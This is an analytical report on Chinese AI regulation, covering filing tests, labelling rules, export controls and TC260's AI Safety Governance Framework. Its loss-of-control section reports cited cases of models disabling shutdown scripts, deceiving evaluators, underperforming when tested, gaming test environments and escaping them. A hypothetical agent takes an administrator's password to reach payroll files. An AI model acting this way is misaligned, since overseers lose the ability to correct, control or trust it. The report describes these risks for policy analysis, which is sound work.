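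Appendix A of the 2025 standard lists 31 risks:

| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to health |
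| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure |

Seventeen of the 31 risks therefore concern political or social content. None of the 31 concerns a dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a weapon, break into computer systems or escape human control. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and social risks but only 20 on each of the other 14, so the 17 account for 850 of the 1,130 questions whose subject the drafters fixed. The minimum keyword counts and the refusal test cover only those 17.

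This count slightly exaggerates the gap. The "core socialist values" category also covers obscenity and the promotion of violence, which are not political in the narrow sense. An answer that helped someone make a bomb could also fail as harm to health or as content that other laws prohibit. But an assessor would only mark the text as acceptable or not, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities try to measure how far the model could take an attacker who has no expertise. The pass mark would also make no sense for such tests, because a regulator can tolerate a chatbot that insults people from Henan in one raw answer out of ten, but not one that gives working instructions for a pathogen at the same rate.

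These tests also don't involve a determined attempt to trick the model. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* criticised the 2024 draft for this, and the final version still scores the model on its answers to prepared questions. Developers must, however, monitor users' inputs for attacks once the service is running. They must also check the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted by an attacker, and keep training and public operation in separate computing environments. These security duties are substantive, but assessors check them largely through documents and records.

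The older document included one sentence on the dangers that frontier safety researchers worry about. In it, TC260 told providers to watch the long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to attend to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for these risks. The drafters of the national standard removed the sentence in May 2024 and did not restore it in the final text, so the documents on filing no longer mention catastrophic risk. The removal may not reflect a loss of interest. A general warning fits awkwardly into a standard that assessors apply clause by clause, and TC260 covers the same dangers in its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework.

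The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a developer does not break the law just by missing a threshold. In practice the standard is closer to a minimum. Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, as reporting that provincial offices often want better scores than the standard specifies. NetEase advised clients to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

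It is harder to judge how honestly companies carry out their own tests. Under TC260-003, at least three responsible people had to sign an in-house assessment, including the company's legal representative. Developers could hire an outside assessor instead, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially none did. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden training data and hide it. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), by translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how far companies rushing out new models will follow the standards. It also criticises the fact that the full texts of new standards often appear months late.

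The government's own tests are a better safeguard, but the CAC does not publish what its testers ask. They may well ask for help with malware or explosives, though all the insiders Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 expected content security to be the main focus. The access is useful whatever the questions are, because officials already examine models before launch and can keep them offline. If the leadership wanted to test public chatbots for dangerous capabilities, the CAC could add such a test to the existing process without a new law.

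### Labels, the Cybersecurity Law and humanlike services

The Interim Measures required labels on generated images and video from the start. In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies issued broader labelling measures, which took effect that September and also cover text and audio. Providers must add a label people can see or hear, and another in the file's metadata that identifies the content as generated and names the provider. Online platforms must check the metadata of what users post and mark posts as generated, possibly generated or suspected of being generated. A provider may give a user who asks a copy without the visible label, if it has explained the user's responsibilities and keeps a record for at least six months.

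Labels help people recognise deepfakes and help the police trace them, but they don't limit what a model can do. They also depend on the service adding them. Someone running a downloaded model at home can leave them off, even if posting the unlabelled result breaks the rules.

Article 20, the AI provision in the amended Cybersecurity Law, covers research support, safety supervision, ethical norms, and the monitoring and assessment of risks. Like Article 3 of the Interim Measures, it sets out what the state should support and strengthen, and requires no new tests or reports from developers. It matters mainly because it gives AI safety supervision a basis in a statute from the national legislature, which ranks above departmental rules. The amended law's higher maximum fines could also apply to chatbot providers, because regulators can punish breaches of the Interim Measures under the Cybersecurity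 Law.

The most detailed new duties of 2026 concern AI companions. In April the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and two other departments issued interim measures on humanlike interactive services, which took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The list of prohibitions begins with threats to national security and incitement to subvert the state. Xinhua reports that providers also may not generate content that encourages suicide or self-harm, flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence that damages real relationships, or manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions.

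Providers of humanlike AI services may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's guide to the rules, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (Zhang and Cai, 2026). They must submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office in certain cases, including when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If a user seems to be growing dependent, the service must remind them, for example in a pop-up window, that they are interacting with AI (Hong Kong China News Agency, *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, 2026).

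Unlike the rules on forbidden content, these measures address how a model behaves towards a person over time. Alignment researchers also study excessive flattery and manipulation, so the CAC's concerns overlap here with those of frontier safety researchers. The measures' weakness is their scope, which excludes customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* ("From functional drift to cost pressure"), points out that people can also become dependent on a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and asks whether regulators can draw the line by type of service.

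The same exclusion probably covers most AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or booking travel. An agent that generates content for the Chinese public would still come under the Interim Measures and have to file. But the content tests in GB/T 45654-2025 sample answers to questions, so they would not show whether an agent deletes files or misuses a password.

### The planned AI law and the draft export controls

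A general AI law has been on China's agenda for years. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reports that in June 2023 the State Council planned to submit a draft to the national legislature, and that several sources then expected one no earlier than late 2024. In March 2026, He Rong, the justice minister, spoke only of faster research on AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation") reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, and that there was still no such law.

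Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. If the drafters take "whole life cycle" literally, the law could cover models during training and internal use, which the Interim Measures exempt. That would be a larger change for frontier developers than any new content rule. Caixin's report contains no date or draft text, and no sign that the law will address catastrophic risks. The announcement came from the NDRC, which coordinates AI Plus. That may be significant, but one official's remarks at a press conference are weak evidence of who will write the law.

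The draft export controls may affect developers sooner. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The ministries would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on the state's key sensitive data. The ban would also cover agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs.

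The ministries distinguished transferring technology from providing a service. The controls would apply to a company that deployed a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not if foreigners used the model through a website, app or API. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The catalogue is still a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it was published.

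Officials presented the proposal in familiar terms. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) pairs national security and the protection of core technologies with a commitment to openness, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. The commerce ministry also listed preventing misuse as an aim, but the two AI bans that Global Times describes depend on whose data went into a model and whom an agent serves. The bans would keep state secrets and strategic technology in China, but a model trained entirely on public data could fall outside both even if it were dangerous to everyone.

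### One model in three settings

If a Chinese company trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, the company's legal duties depend much more on how it uses the model than on that ability.

| Duty | Used only inside the company | Offered as a chatbot in China | Released as open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filing with the CAC | None | Yes | Probably none for the release itself |
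| Content tests under GB/T 45654-2025 | None | Yes, as part of filing | Only when a provider files a service that uses the model |
| Labels on output | None | Yes | Mainly for services that use the model |
| Rules on humanlike services | None | Only with continuing emotional interaction | Only for such services |
| Draft export controls | Only if technology goes abroad | Not for access by website, app or API | Possibly a simplified licence |
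| General laws on data, cybersecurity and crime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific test for dangerous capabilities | None | None | None |

When engineers use the model inside the company to write code and look for flaws in its own systems, the exemption in Article 2 applies, so the company doesn't have to file anything or pass a question-bank test. It still has to obey the criminal law, protect personal data and secure its networks. It might also need the science ministry's outside ethics review if the research involves highly autonomous decision systems. None of these rules requires the company to tell a regulator that the model can attack computers, or to test whether the model acts outside its instructions. Yet the weights could be stolen, or the company could lose control of the model, before any member of the public has used it.

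Almost all of the rules apply once the company offers the model as a public chatbot. The company must assess the model, give officials test accounts and wait for a filing number. It must also label the output, run a complaints channel, monitor what users type and display the filing number. If it finds someone using the chatbot for illegal hacking, Article 14 requires it to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report to the authorities. This duty is relevant to the model's hacking ability, but it applies only after the company has discovered the misuse. Before launch, the model could pass every numerical test in the table of thresholds without anyone measuring how well it can hack.

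The Interim Measures do not mention open weights, which are a model's trained parameters, published for anyone to download, run and alter. How the Measures apply to such a release is a matter of interpretation. Article 2 covers providing a content-generation service to the public, and publishing a file does not obviously count as that. If it does not, the company does not have to file for the release, but whoever puts the model into a chatbot for Chinese users becomes the provider and has to file, or perhaps only register if the model is already on the CAC's list.

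Filing duties could arguably extend to developers that only publish a model's weights. Article 22 defines providers to include those who offer generative AI services through programmable interfaces "and other means", and an official could stretch those words to cover a download. The 2022 rules on deepfakes also put filing duties on companies that supply technical support to a service, which might include a model's publisher. The question may seldom come up, because a developer that also runs a chatbot on the same model has to file the chatbot anyway. That filing would cover the service Chinese users see, but people elsewhere could still download the weights, train the model to stop refusing requests and run it without the company's filters or monitoring.

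TC260-003 had required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to choose one already on the CAC's list, which gave developers of open models a reason to file if they wanted Chinese customers. The drafters dropped this clause from the national standard. The draft export controls could instead give officials a chance to review some open models before publication, since a first release of weights containing restricted technology might need a simplified licence. What officials looked for would depend on the licensing criteria, and the two reported AI bans are based on state data and government use, not the ability to hack.

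## Safety standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese law does not require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but the committees that write China's technical standards have described such dangers since 2024, mainly in the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework covers risks ranging from biased training data to AI that escapes human control. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a new version each September. In May 2024, the drafters of the filing standard cut its warning about weapons and self-copying AI, but the warning reappeared four months later in the framework's first version.

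### Who writes the standards

Three parts of the government share responsibility for AI standards. TC260 drafts standards on cybersecurity, data and generative AI under the CAC's guidance. MIIT, the industry ministry, set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, whose remit includes data sets, hardware, testing and AI risk. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China approve and issue national standards, whichever committee drafted them.

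The CAC can use TC260 to keep shaping AI policy without passing new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article on the framework's second version. This account of the agency's motives is plausible because seven government bodies signed the 2023 rules on generative AI, whereas TC260 can publish a framework without their signatures.

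Officials and companies draft these texts together. For the third version, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and other research institutes and companies, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). Sheehan and Singer (2025) found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the second version's acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei alongside leading laboratories, universities and technical institutes close to the government. This arrangement gives officials access to people who know how models fail, but it also lets companies help set the standards they will later have to meet, and few would propose a test that their own next model might fail.

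### How a voluntary text acquires force

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, Ng describes Chinese AI policy as layered, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The standards are also layered, with group standards near the bottom. Industry associations issue these for voluntary use. One example is the China Software Industry Association's (中国软件行业协会) *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025).

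| Type of text | Example | Issued by | Formal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Labelling of AI-generated content | Market regulator and Standardization Administration | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025, the filing tests | Market regulator and Standardization Administration | Voluntary |
| Committee technical document | TC260-003, the earlier filing tests | TC260 | Voluntary |
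| Group standard (T/) | Agent behaviour | Industry association | Voluntary |
| Framework | AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260 | Guidance |

A standard's formal status is a poor guide to whether a company can safely ignore it, since officials already treat the voluntary filing standard as a minimum. If a ministry or a state-owned bank writes a standard into a tender, the winning bidder has to meet it under the contract. China's Standardization Law requires a company's products to meet the technical requirements of any standard the company publicly says it follows. Legislators or regulators can also cite a recommended standard in a binding rule.

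The framework is too general for most of these routes, so someone first has to turn its contents into a standard with testable clauses. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance described one way to do this in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on"). Industry bodies would collect cases and incident reports, bring users and security firms together to write group standards, and later help some of these become industry or national standards.

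Regulators can also use the framework as it is. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a 标尺, or yardstick, in a state television interview that appears in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* ("AI safety governance upgraded again," 2026). Wen expects officials to measure the companies they supervise against it, and companies to win customers' trust by following it. This is one scholar's expectation, but it fits a system in which officials have wide discretion over filings.

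Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States has done with the comparable framework from NIST, the American standards institute. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed in January 2025, four months after the framework's first version, and standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect later that year. But labelling is a favourable example, because the CAC published draft labelling rules within a week of the first version, so the framework probably recorded work already under way. Specifying where a label should go is also far easier than specifying how to test whether a model resists shutdown.

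### The versions of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Each version of TC260's framework lists risks, proposes technical countermeasures and measures for government and industry, and then gives guidelines for different groups of developers and users. The drafters have mainly changed which risks they cover, how they grade them, and how seriously they take loss of control.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
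| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main new concern | First general list of AI risks | Open models, jobs, catastrophic risks | Agents |
| Principles | Four | Adds an appendix on trustworthy AI, with human control first | Five, the last on preventing loss of control |
| Risk classes | Inherent flaws; risks in use | Adds wider effects on society | Same three, with separate headings for agents and robots |
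| Grading | None, only a proposal | By use, level of intelligence and scale | Same factors, with measures to match the grade |
| Loss of control | A future possibility, last on the list | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Cases from industry reports, under model safety |
| Legal status | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divided risks into those inherent in AI, such as unexplainable decisions and poisoned data, and those that come from using it. The first risk listed in the second group was harmful information and content, the CAC's traditional concern. Further down that list, TC260 warned that AI could help people without expert knowledge to design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It asked developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training, and to trace how customers used their systems.

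In version 2.0, TC260 gave more detail on weapons, warning that extremists could get the relevant knowledge through AI systems that search outside documents before answering. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses, during training. TC260 still proposed excluding sensitive training data, which does not show how much a finished model could help an attacker.

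DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) pointed out that Version 1.0 did not grade risks. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, has four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable, with different rules for each. But TC260 did propose that the government register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". This comes close to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. However, TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and a developer can continue after registering a system.

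The 2025 version introduced grading by three factors: where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people use it. Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and calls for countermeasures to match the grade. Two of the three factors concern use, so a very capable model might receive a low grade before launch, when only a few engineers can use it. The 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap.

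### Equal weight and first priority

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) takes the overall approach of giving development and security equal weight while treating AI innovation and development as the first priority (坚持发展和安全并重，以促进人工智能创新发展为第一要务). The next clause makes preventing AI risks the 出发点和落脚点, which the English text of version 1.0 translates as "the starting point and ultimate goal". All three clauses date from 2024.

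Taken literally, these phrases conflict. If two goals have equal weight, neither can be the first priority, and it is hard to see how innovation can come first if preventing risk is the ultimate goal. The 2025 white paper on national security has the same problem. TC260 may simply have put several approved phrases next to one another.

The clauses are consistent if innovation is the default and security is a minimum that every project must meet. Version 3.0 offers some support for this reading. In the first of its five principles, TC260 encourages innovation and favours allowing new products room for error, then calls for strict defence of the "safety bottom line" (安全底线) and prompt action on risks to the public, national security or human survival. In a longer text of the television interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen described a similar approach as a "dynamic balance" in which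 safety requirements rise and fall with the risks that emerge.

Under this reading, "equal weight" is misleading, because innovation takes priority above the minimum and security takes priority below it. The outcome then depends on where the minimum lies and who decides whether a project has fallen below it. TC260's principles specify neither, so a company that wants to release a model can usually argue that it meets the minimum. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". The wording of version 3.0 is no reason to change that judgement, although the framework's list of risks has become much more serious.

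In its January 2026 safety report, CAICT, MIIT's research academy, avoids the conflict between development and security by treating security as part of development. It wants a "safety core" (安全内核) inside the "development flywheel" (发展飞轮), arguing that industry cannot grow sustainably without one. That is true of safety measures that customers value, such as reducing hallucinations, but less obviously true of holding back a profitable model because of a small chance of disaster.

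In the 2024 principles, TC260's overall approach included protecting "national sovereignty, security and development interests". The equivalent passage in version 3.0 omits this and calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. The list of harms that require prompt action has also been reordered. It used to begin with national security, and now begins with the rights of the public and ends with national security and the survival of humanity. The new list may run from the smallest harm to the largest, so the change in order does not show that national security has become a lower priority.

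### Loss of control and models that deceive their evaluators

In 2024, TC260 put loss of control last in its list of AI risks, under ethics. It suggested that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The countermeasures for ethical risks covered discrimination and emergency controls for AI in key sectors, but gave developers little guidance on self-copying models.

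Version 2.0 added circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the new version's most important changes.

By 2026 the drafters were treating parts of the problem as having already happened. Under model safety, TC260 lists models that break rules to finish a task, take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It also cites industry reports that some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, and broke out of it into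 real outside systems. TC260 does not name the models or their developers.

Deception is a particular problem for a standards committee because filing, self-assessment and outside checks all depend on a model behaving in tests roughly as it will in use. TC260 acknowledges that deception makes safety evaluations less valid. Expanding a question bank from 2,000 questions to 10,000 would not solve this, because a model that recognises the test can answer the extra questions just as carefully.

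In the preface, TC260 sees signs that AI development is accelerating itself as models learn to optimise and improve themselves, and it calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of development could exceed human foresight and control. It does not include self-improvement among the specific risks it lists for models and algorithms. Its principle on loss of control is also general. There, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control.

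The preface also includes "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and control" as a guiding principle. Xinhua had used this slogan as the title of its commentary on Xi's July speech. The slogan took roughly two months to reach TC260, while the pairing of development and security had taken about a decade, partly because a voluntary framework is quicker to revise than a national standard.

Chinese officials and experts differ on how important loss of control is. The state security minister left it out of his list of AI risks that same September. A major state-affiliated think tank had earlier called it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported on the day of the release that Chinese policymakers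 had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers were warning about. The framework is good evidence that Chinese technical experts take loss of control seriously, but it does not show that the leadership would accept slower growth to prevent it.

### Open models, sandboxes and export controls

Open weights became a major subject in version 2.0 of the framework, released in 2025. TC260 warned that defects in an open model could spread to every product built on it, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They find the countermeasure unsatisfying because TC260 asked only for stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

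Version 3.0 describes weaknesses in both closed and open models. TC260 writes that the company behind a closed model designs the safeguards alone, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

Some of these weaknesses are harder to fix than others. The developer of a closed model can admit auditors or correct a fault later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Chinese developers argue, according to The Straits Times, that open models help cybersecurity teams, who can inspect and modify them for defensive work. Version 3.0 also lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, which Wen's interviewer called "red lines". These prohibitions let police and regulators act after misuse, but they don't restrict developers'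 decisions to publish models.

TC260 wants to use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under official supervision with more tolerance for mistakes. The framework also uses "sandbox" in the engineering sense of an isolated computer environment for testing a model. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies linked regulatory sandboxes to the equal weighting of development and security, telling 央广网 that they give innovators room to make and correct errors. Regulatory sandboxes suit contained errors, such as a customer-service bot's wrong answer, better than errors that spread beyond the test.

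The doctrine is most visible in how TC260 treats foreign export controls, which it classes as a risk inherent in AI, in the same group as flawed chips and vulnerable software. TC260 says certain countries use technology monopolies and export controls to obstruct others' development, and could cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. It made almost the same complaint in the 2024 text.

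Including supply disruption in the framework's list of risks makes practical sense, because a hospital that relies on a foreign AI service is in trouble if the supplier disconnects it. But a chip shortage mostly limits what developers can build and doesn't make any model less safe in the engineering sense. It belongs on the list only if *anquan* includes a country's ability to develop without foreign permission, as party doctrine holds.

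### An agent that exceeds its permissions

Government guidance from 2026, which Sinocism published in translation, defines AI agents as systems that perceive, remember, decide, interact and act with some autonomy. A company might let an agent read calendars and write reports. To finish a report on staff costs, the agent might then find an administrator's password and open the payroll files.

The first step is to classify the risk. In TC260's list, this could be a misuse of identity and permissions, where poor controls or a stolen credential let an agent use tools or data it should not. It could equally be a model risk, if the model got around its limits to complete the task. If the agent had attacked the payroll system to get in, the case would also fall under autonomous cyberattacks. The classification affects who should fix the problem, because the employer could tighten a badly configured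 account, but only the developer could retrain a model that seeks out passwords.

The next step is grading, which should rank an agent that handles a small firm's calendars below one that controls equipment in a power station, and a product with ten million users above one with ten. TC260 intended sector regulators to adapt the 2025 grading system to their own fields, so a bank regulator and an energy regulator might treat the same model differently. This is sensible for the calendar agent but works less well for the model's developer, who has to decide how to train the model before knowing who will use it.

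The list of possible countermeasures has grown over the years. In 2024, TC260 told developers to remove features that people might abuse and to keep a system within its preset scope. Circuit breakers were added in 2025. A report covered in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* recommends limits on agents' behaviour and autonomy, and mechanisms for people to intervene. It also proposes eight standards on agents, six of them for the next one to two years, including one on security testing and another on classifying applications. TC260 had already made agent safety one of six priorities for its AI safety standards in 2026. The appendix on managing agents' risks takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text of version 3.0.

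The last step is guidance for the companies involved. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them. According to 央广网, companies should build safety requirements into every stage from design to retirement, and be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. In the payroll case, a company would need to notice the unusual access, trace it to the agent and revoke the password.

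The framework is guidance, so none of these steps obliges the developer to stop training, selling or publishing the model. A circuit breaker shuts down a running agent, which is much narrower than cancelling a release. If the agent were a public service in China, the CAC could refuse its filing, and a court could act if someone broke the law. Those powers come from other rules, and neither depends on the agent reaching a particular level of ability.

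The system for checking AI safety is also unfinished. Li described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out further reviews and spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, which helped draft the framework, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. This gap is significant because grading risks and matching countermeasures to them is of little use if nobody can measure whether the countermeasures work.

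### The industry ministry's benchmark

On 13 July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for AI models. Its staff considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard testing platform to help industry comply, according to the South China Morning Post report *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

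The benchmark is meant to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, which means feeding a system large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. They also plan to check for data leaks, hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The jailbreak tests would improve on the filing tests, which include none.

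The range of risks seems much less new. The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing standard, so the centre is probably using the same list. If so, the benchmark will apply tougher methods to the same risks, without measuring whether a model can help make a weapon or escape human control. "Value alignment" could include deception or power-seeking, but in Chinese standards it may just as easily mean agreement with core socialist values.

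An earlier project shows why the published results matter more than the list of topics. CAICT's safety benchmark had included subjects such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", according to the newsletter ChinAI, but the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination. In the hallucination tests described in CAICT's later safety report, all fifteen models had error rates above 10%. Hallucination is a real problem for businesses and comparatively easy to score, so an industry research body has good reasons to start there, but it may also stop there if no one asks for the other results.

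### China's part in international AI standards

ISO and IEC jointly run the main international committee for AI standards, in which national standards bodies vote. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 calls for countries to coordinate their AI rules and technical standards, partly through WAICO, the organisation founded in Shanghai this year. Chinese companies also have a commercial interest in coordination, because a common test would spare them from proving the same thing separately in every market.

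Some Chinese proposals come from company engineers and go to bodies where governments have no formal vote. In July 2026, Han, Chen and colleagues at China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, submitted the draft *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (2026) to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft proposes four main dimensions and 55 metrics for agent security, and evaluation methods that include static tests, dynamic tests and simulated attacks. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it lapses after about six months unless renewed. This one aims only for "informational" status, so it would not become an internet standard even if the task force published it.

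Foreign experts also follow China's domestic texts. SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, circulated an English copy of the first framework and summarised the second in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 encourages such readers by publishing official English versions. Even so, Sheehan and Singer think the framework is written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They point out that China released the 2025 version at its own Cybersecurity Week and, a week later, took a different proposal, on international cooperation in using AI, to the United Nations.

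## China's proposals for global AI governance

Since 2023, the Chinese government has asked other countries to give development and security equal weight in AI. Chinese officials follow this principle when dealing with companies at home, but diplomats use it to make a claim about fairness between states. They argue that every country has a right to develop AI, so no country should hold another back in the name of its own security. They also say that AI must always stay under human control. That requirement could become a serious limit on frontier developers, but none of China's main proposals defines human control.

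### The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General. The *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists the Initiative under agenda items on sustainable development, information security, the Biological Weapons Convention and cybercrime.

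The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) consists of a short preamble and eleven recommendations. The preamble calls on all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies had used the same Chinese phrase in their rules on generative AI three months earlier. China sent the Initiative to a UN panel again in November 2025 as its *Contribution by China* (2025) on science and technology in the age of AI.

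On sovereignty, the Global AI Governance Initiative says that suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the countries they sell to. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". This is close to what Chinese officials call political security at home. A foreign chatbot that criticised one-party rule might violate this principle, depending on who interpreted it. The recommendation on misuse is more conventional. It covers terrorists, extremists and organised crime, and calls for prudence about military AI, particularly from major powers.

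The Global AI Governance Initiative's recommendation on equal rights matters most for frontier AI. It says every country, whatever its size or political system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The initiative calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing the technology on open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It names no country, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier.

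The Initiative does not address the conflict between open access to AI and preventing its misuse. If developers publish capable models for everyone, terrorists and criminals can download them too. A right to use AI also need not include a right to every model. Most governments accept that a country may use nuclear power without being entitled to a weapon design. A similar distinction is possible for AI, but the Initiative does not make one.

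The technical recommendation calls for a system for testing and assessing AI "based on AI risk levels", without specifying the levels or who would run the tests. It also calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Human control was therefore already part of China's position in 2023. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had been more concrete in a briefing to the Security Council that July, comparing uncontrolled AI to a runaway wild horse and calling for humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI.

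### What changed in 2025 and 2026

China's foreign ministry published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on 26 July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of its thirteen points are about development, including industry, infrastructure, data, open-source communities and help for poorer countries. In its tenth point, on safety, the plan calls for risk assessments, management by category and level, shared information about threats, emergency response and ways to trace AI services. It also suggests that leading countries build platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments. This is one of the few ideas in the plan that could help frontier developers directly, because a test in one country could then count in another.

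The plan omits the phrase "equal emphasis on development and security", the demand for human control and the attack on exclusive groups. It refers instead to "controllability" and makes a milder request to reduce technology barriers. The plan may have been meant as a practical document that more governments could support, since the conference published it in its own name. The change does not seem to reflect a new policy, because Xi raised both human control and American restrictions again a year later.

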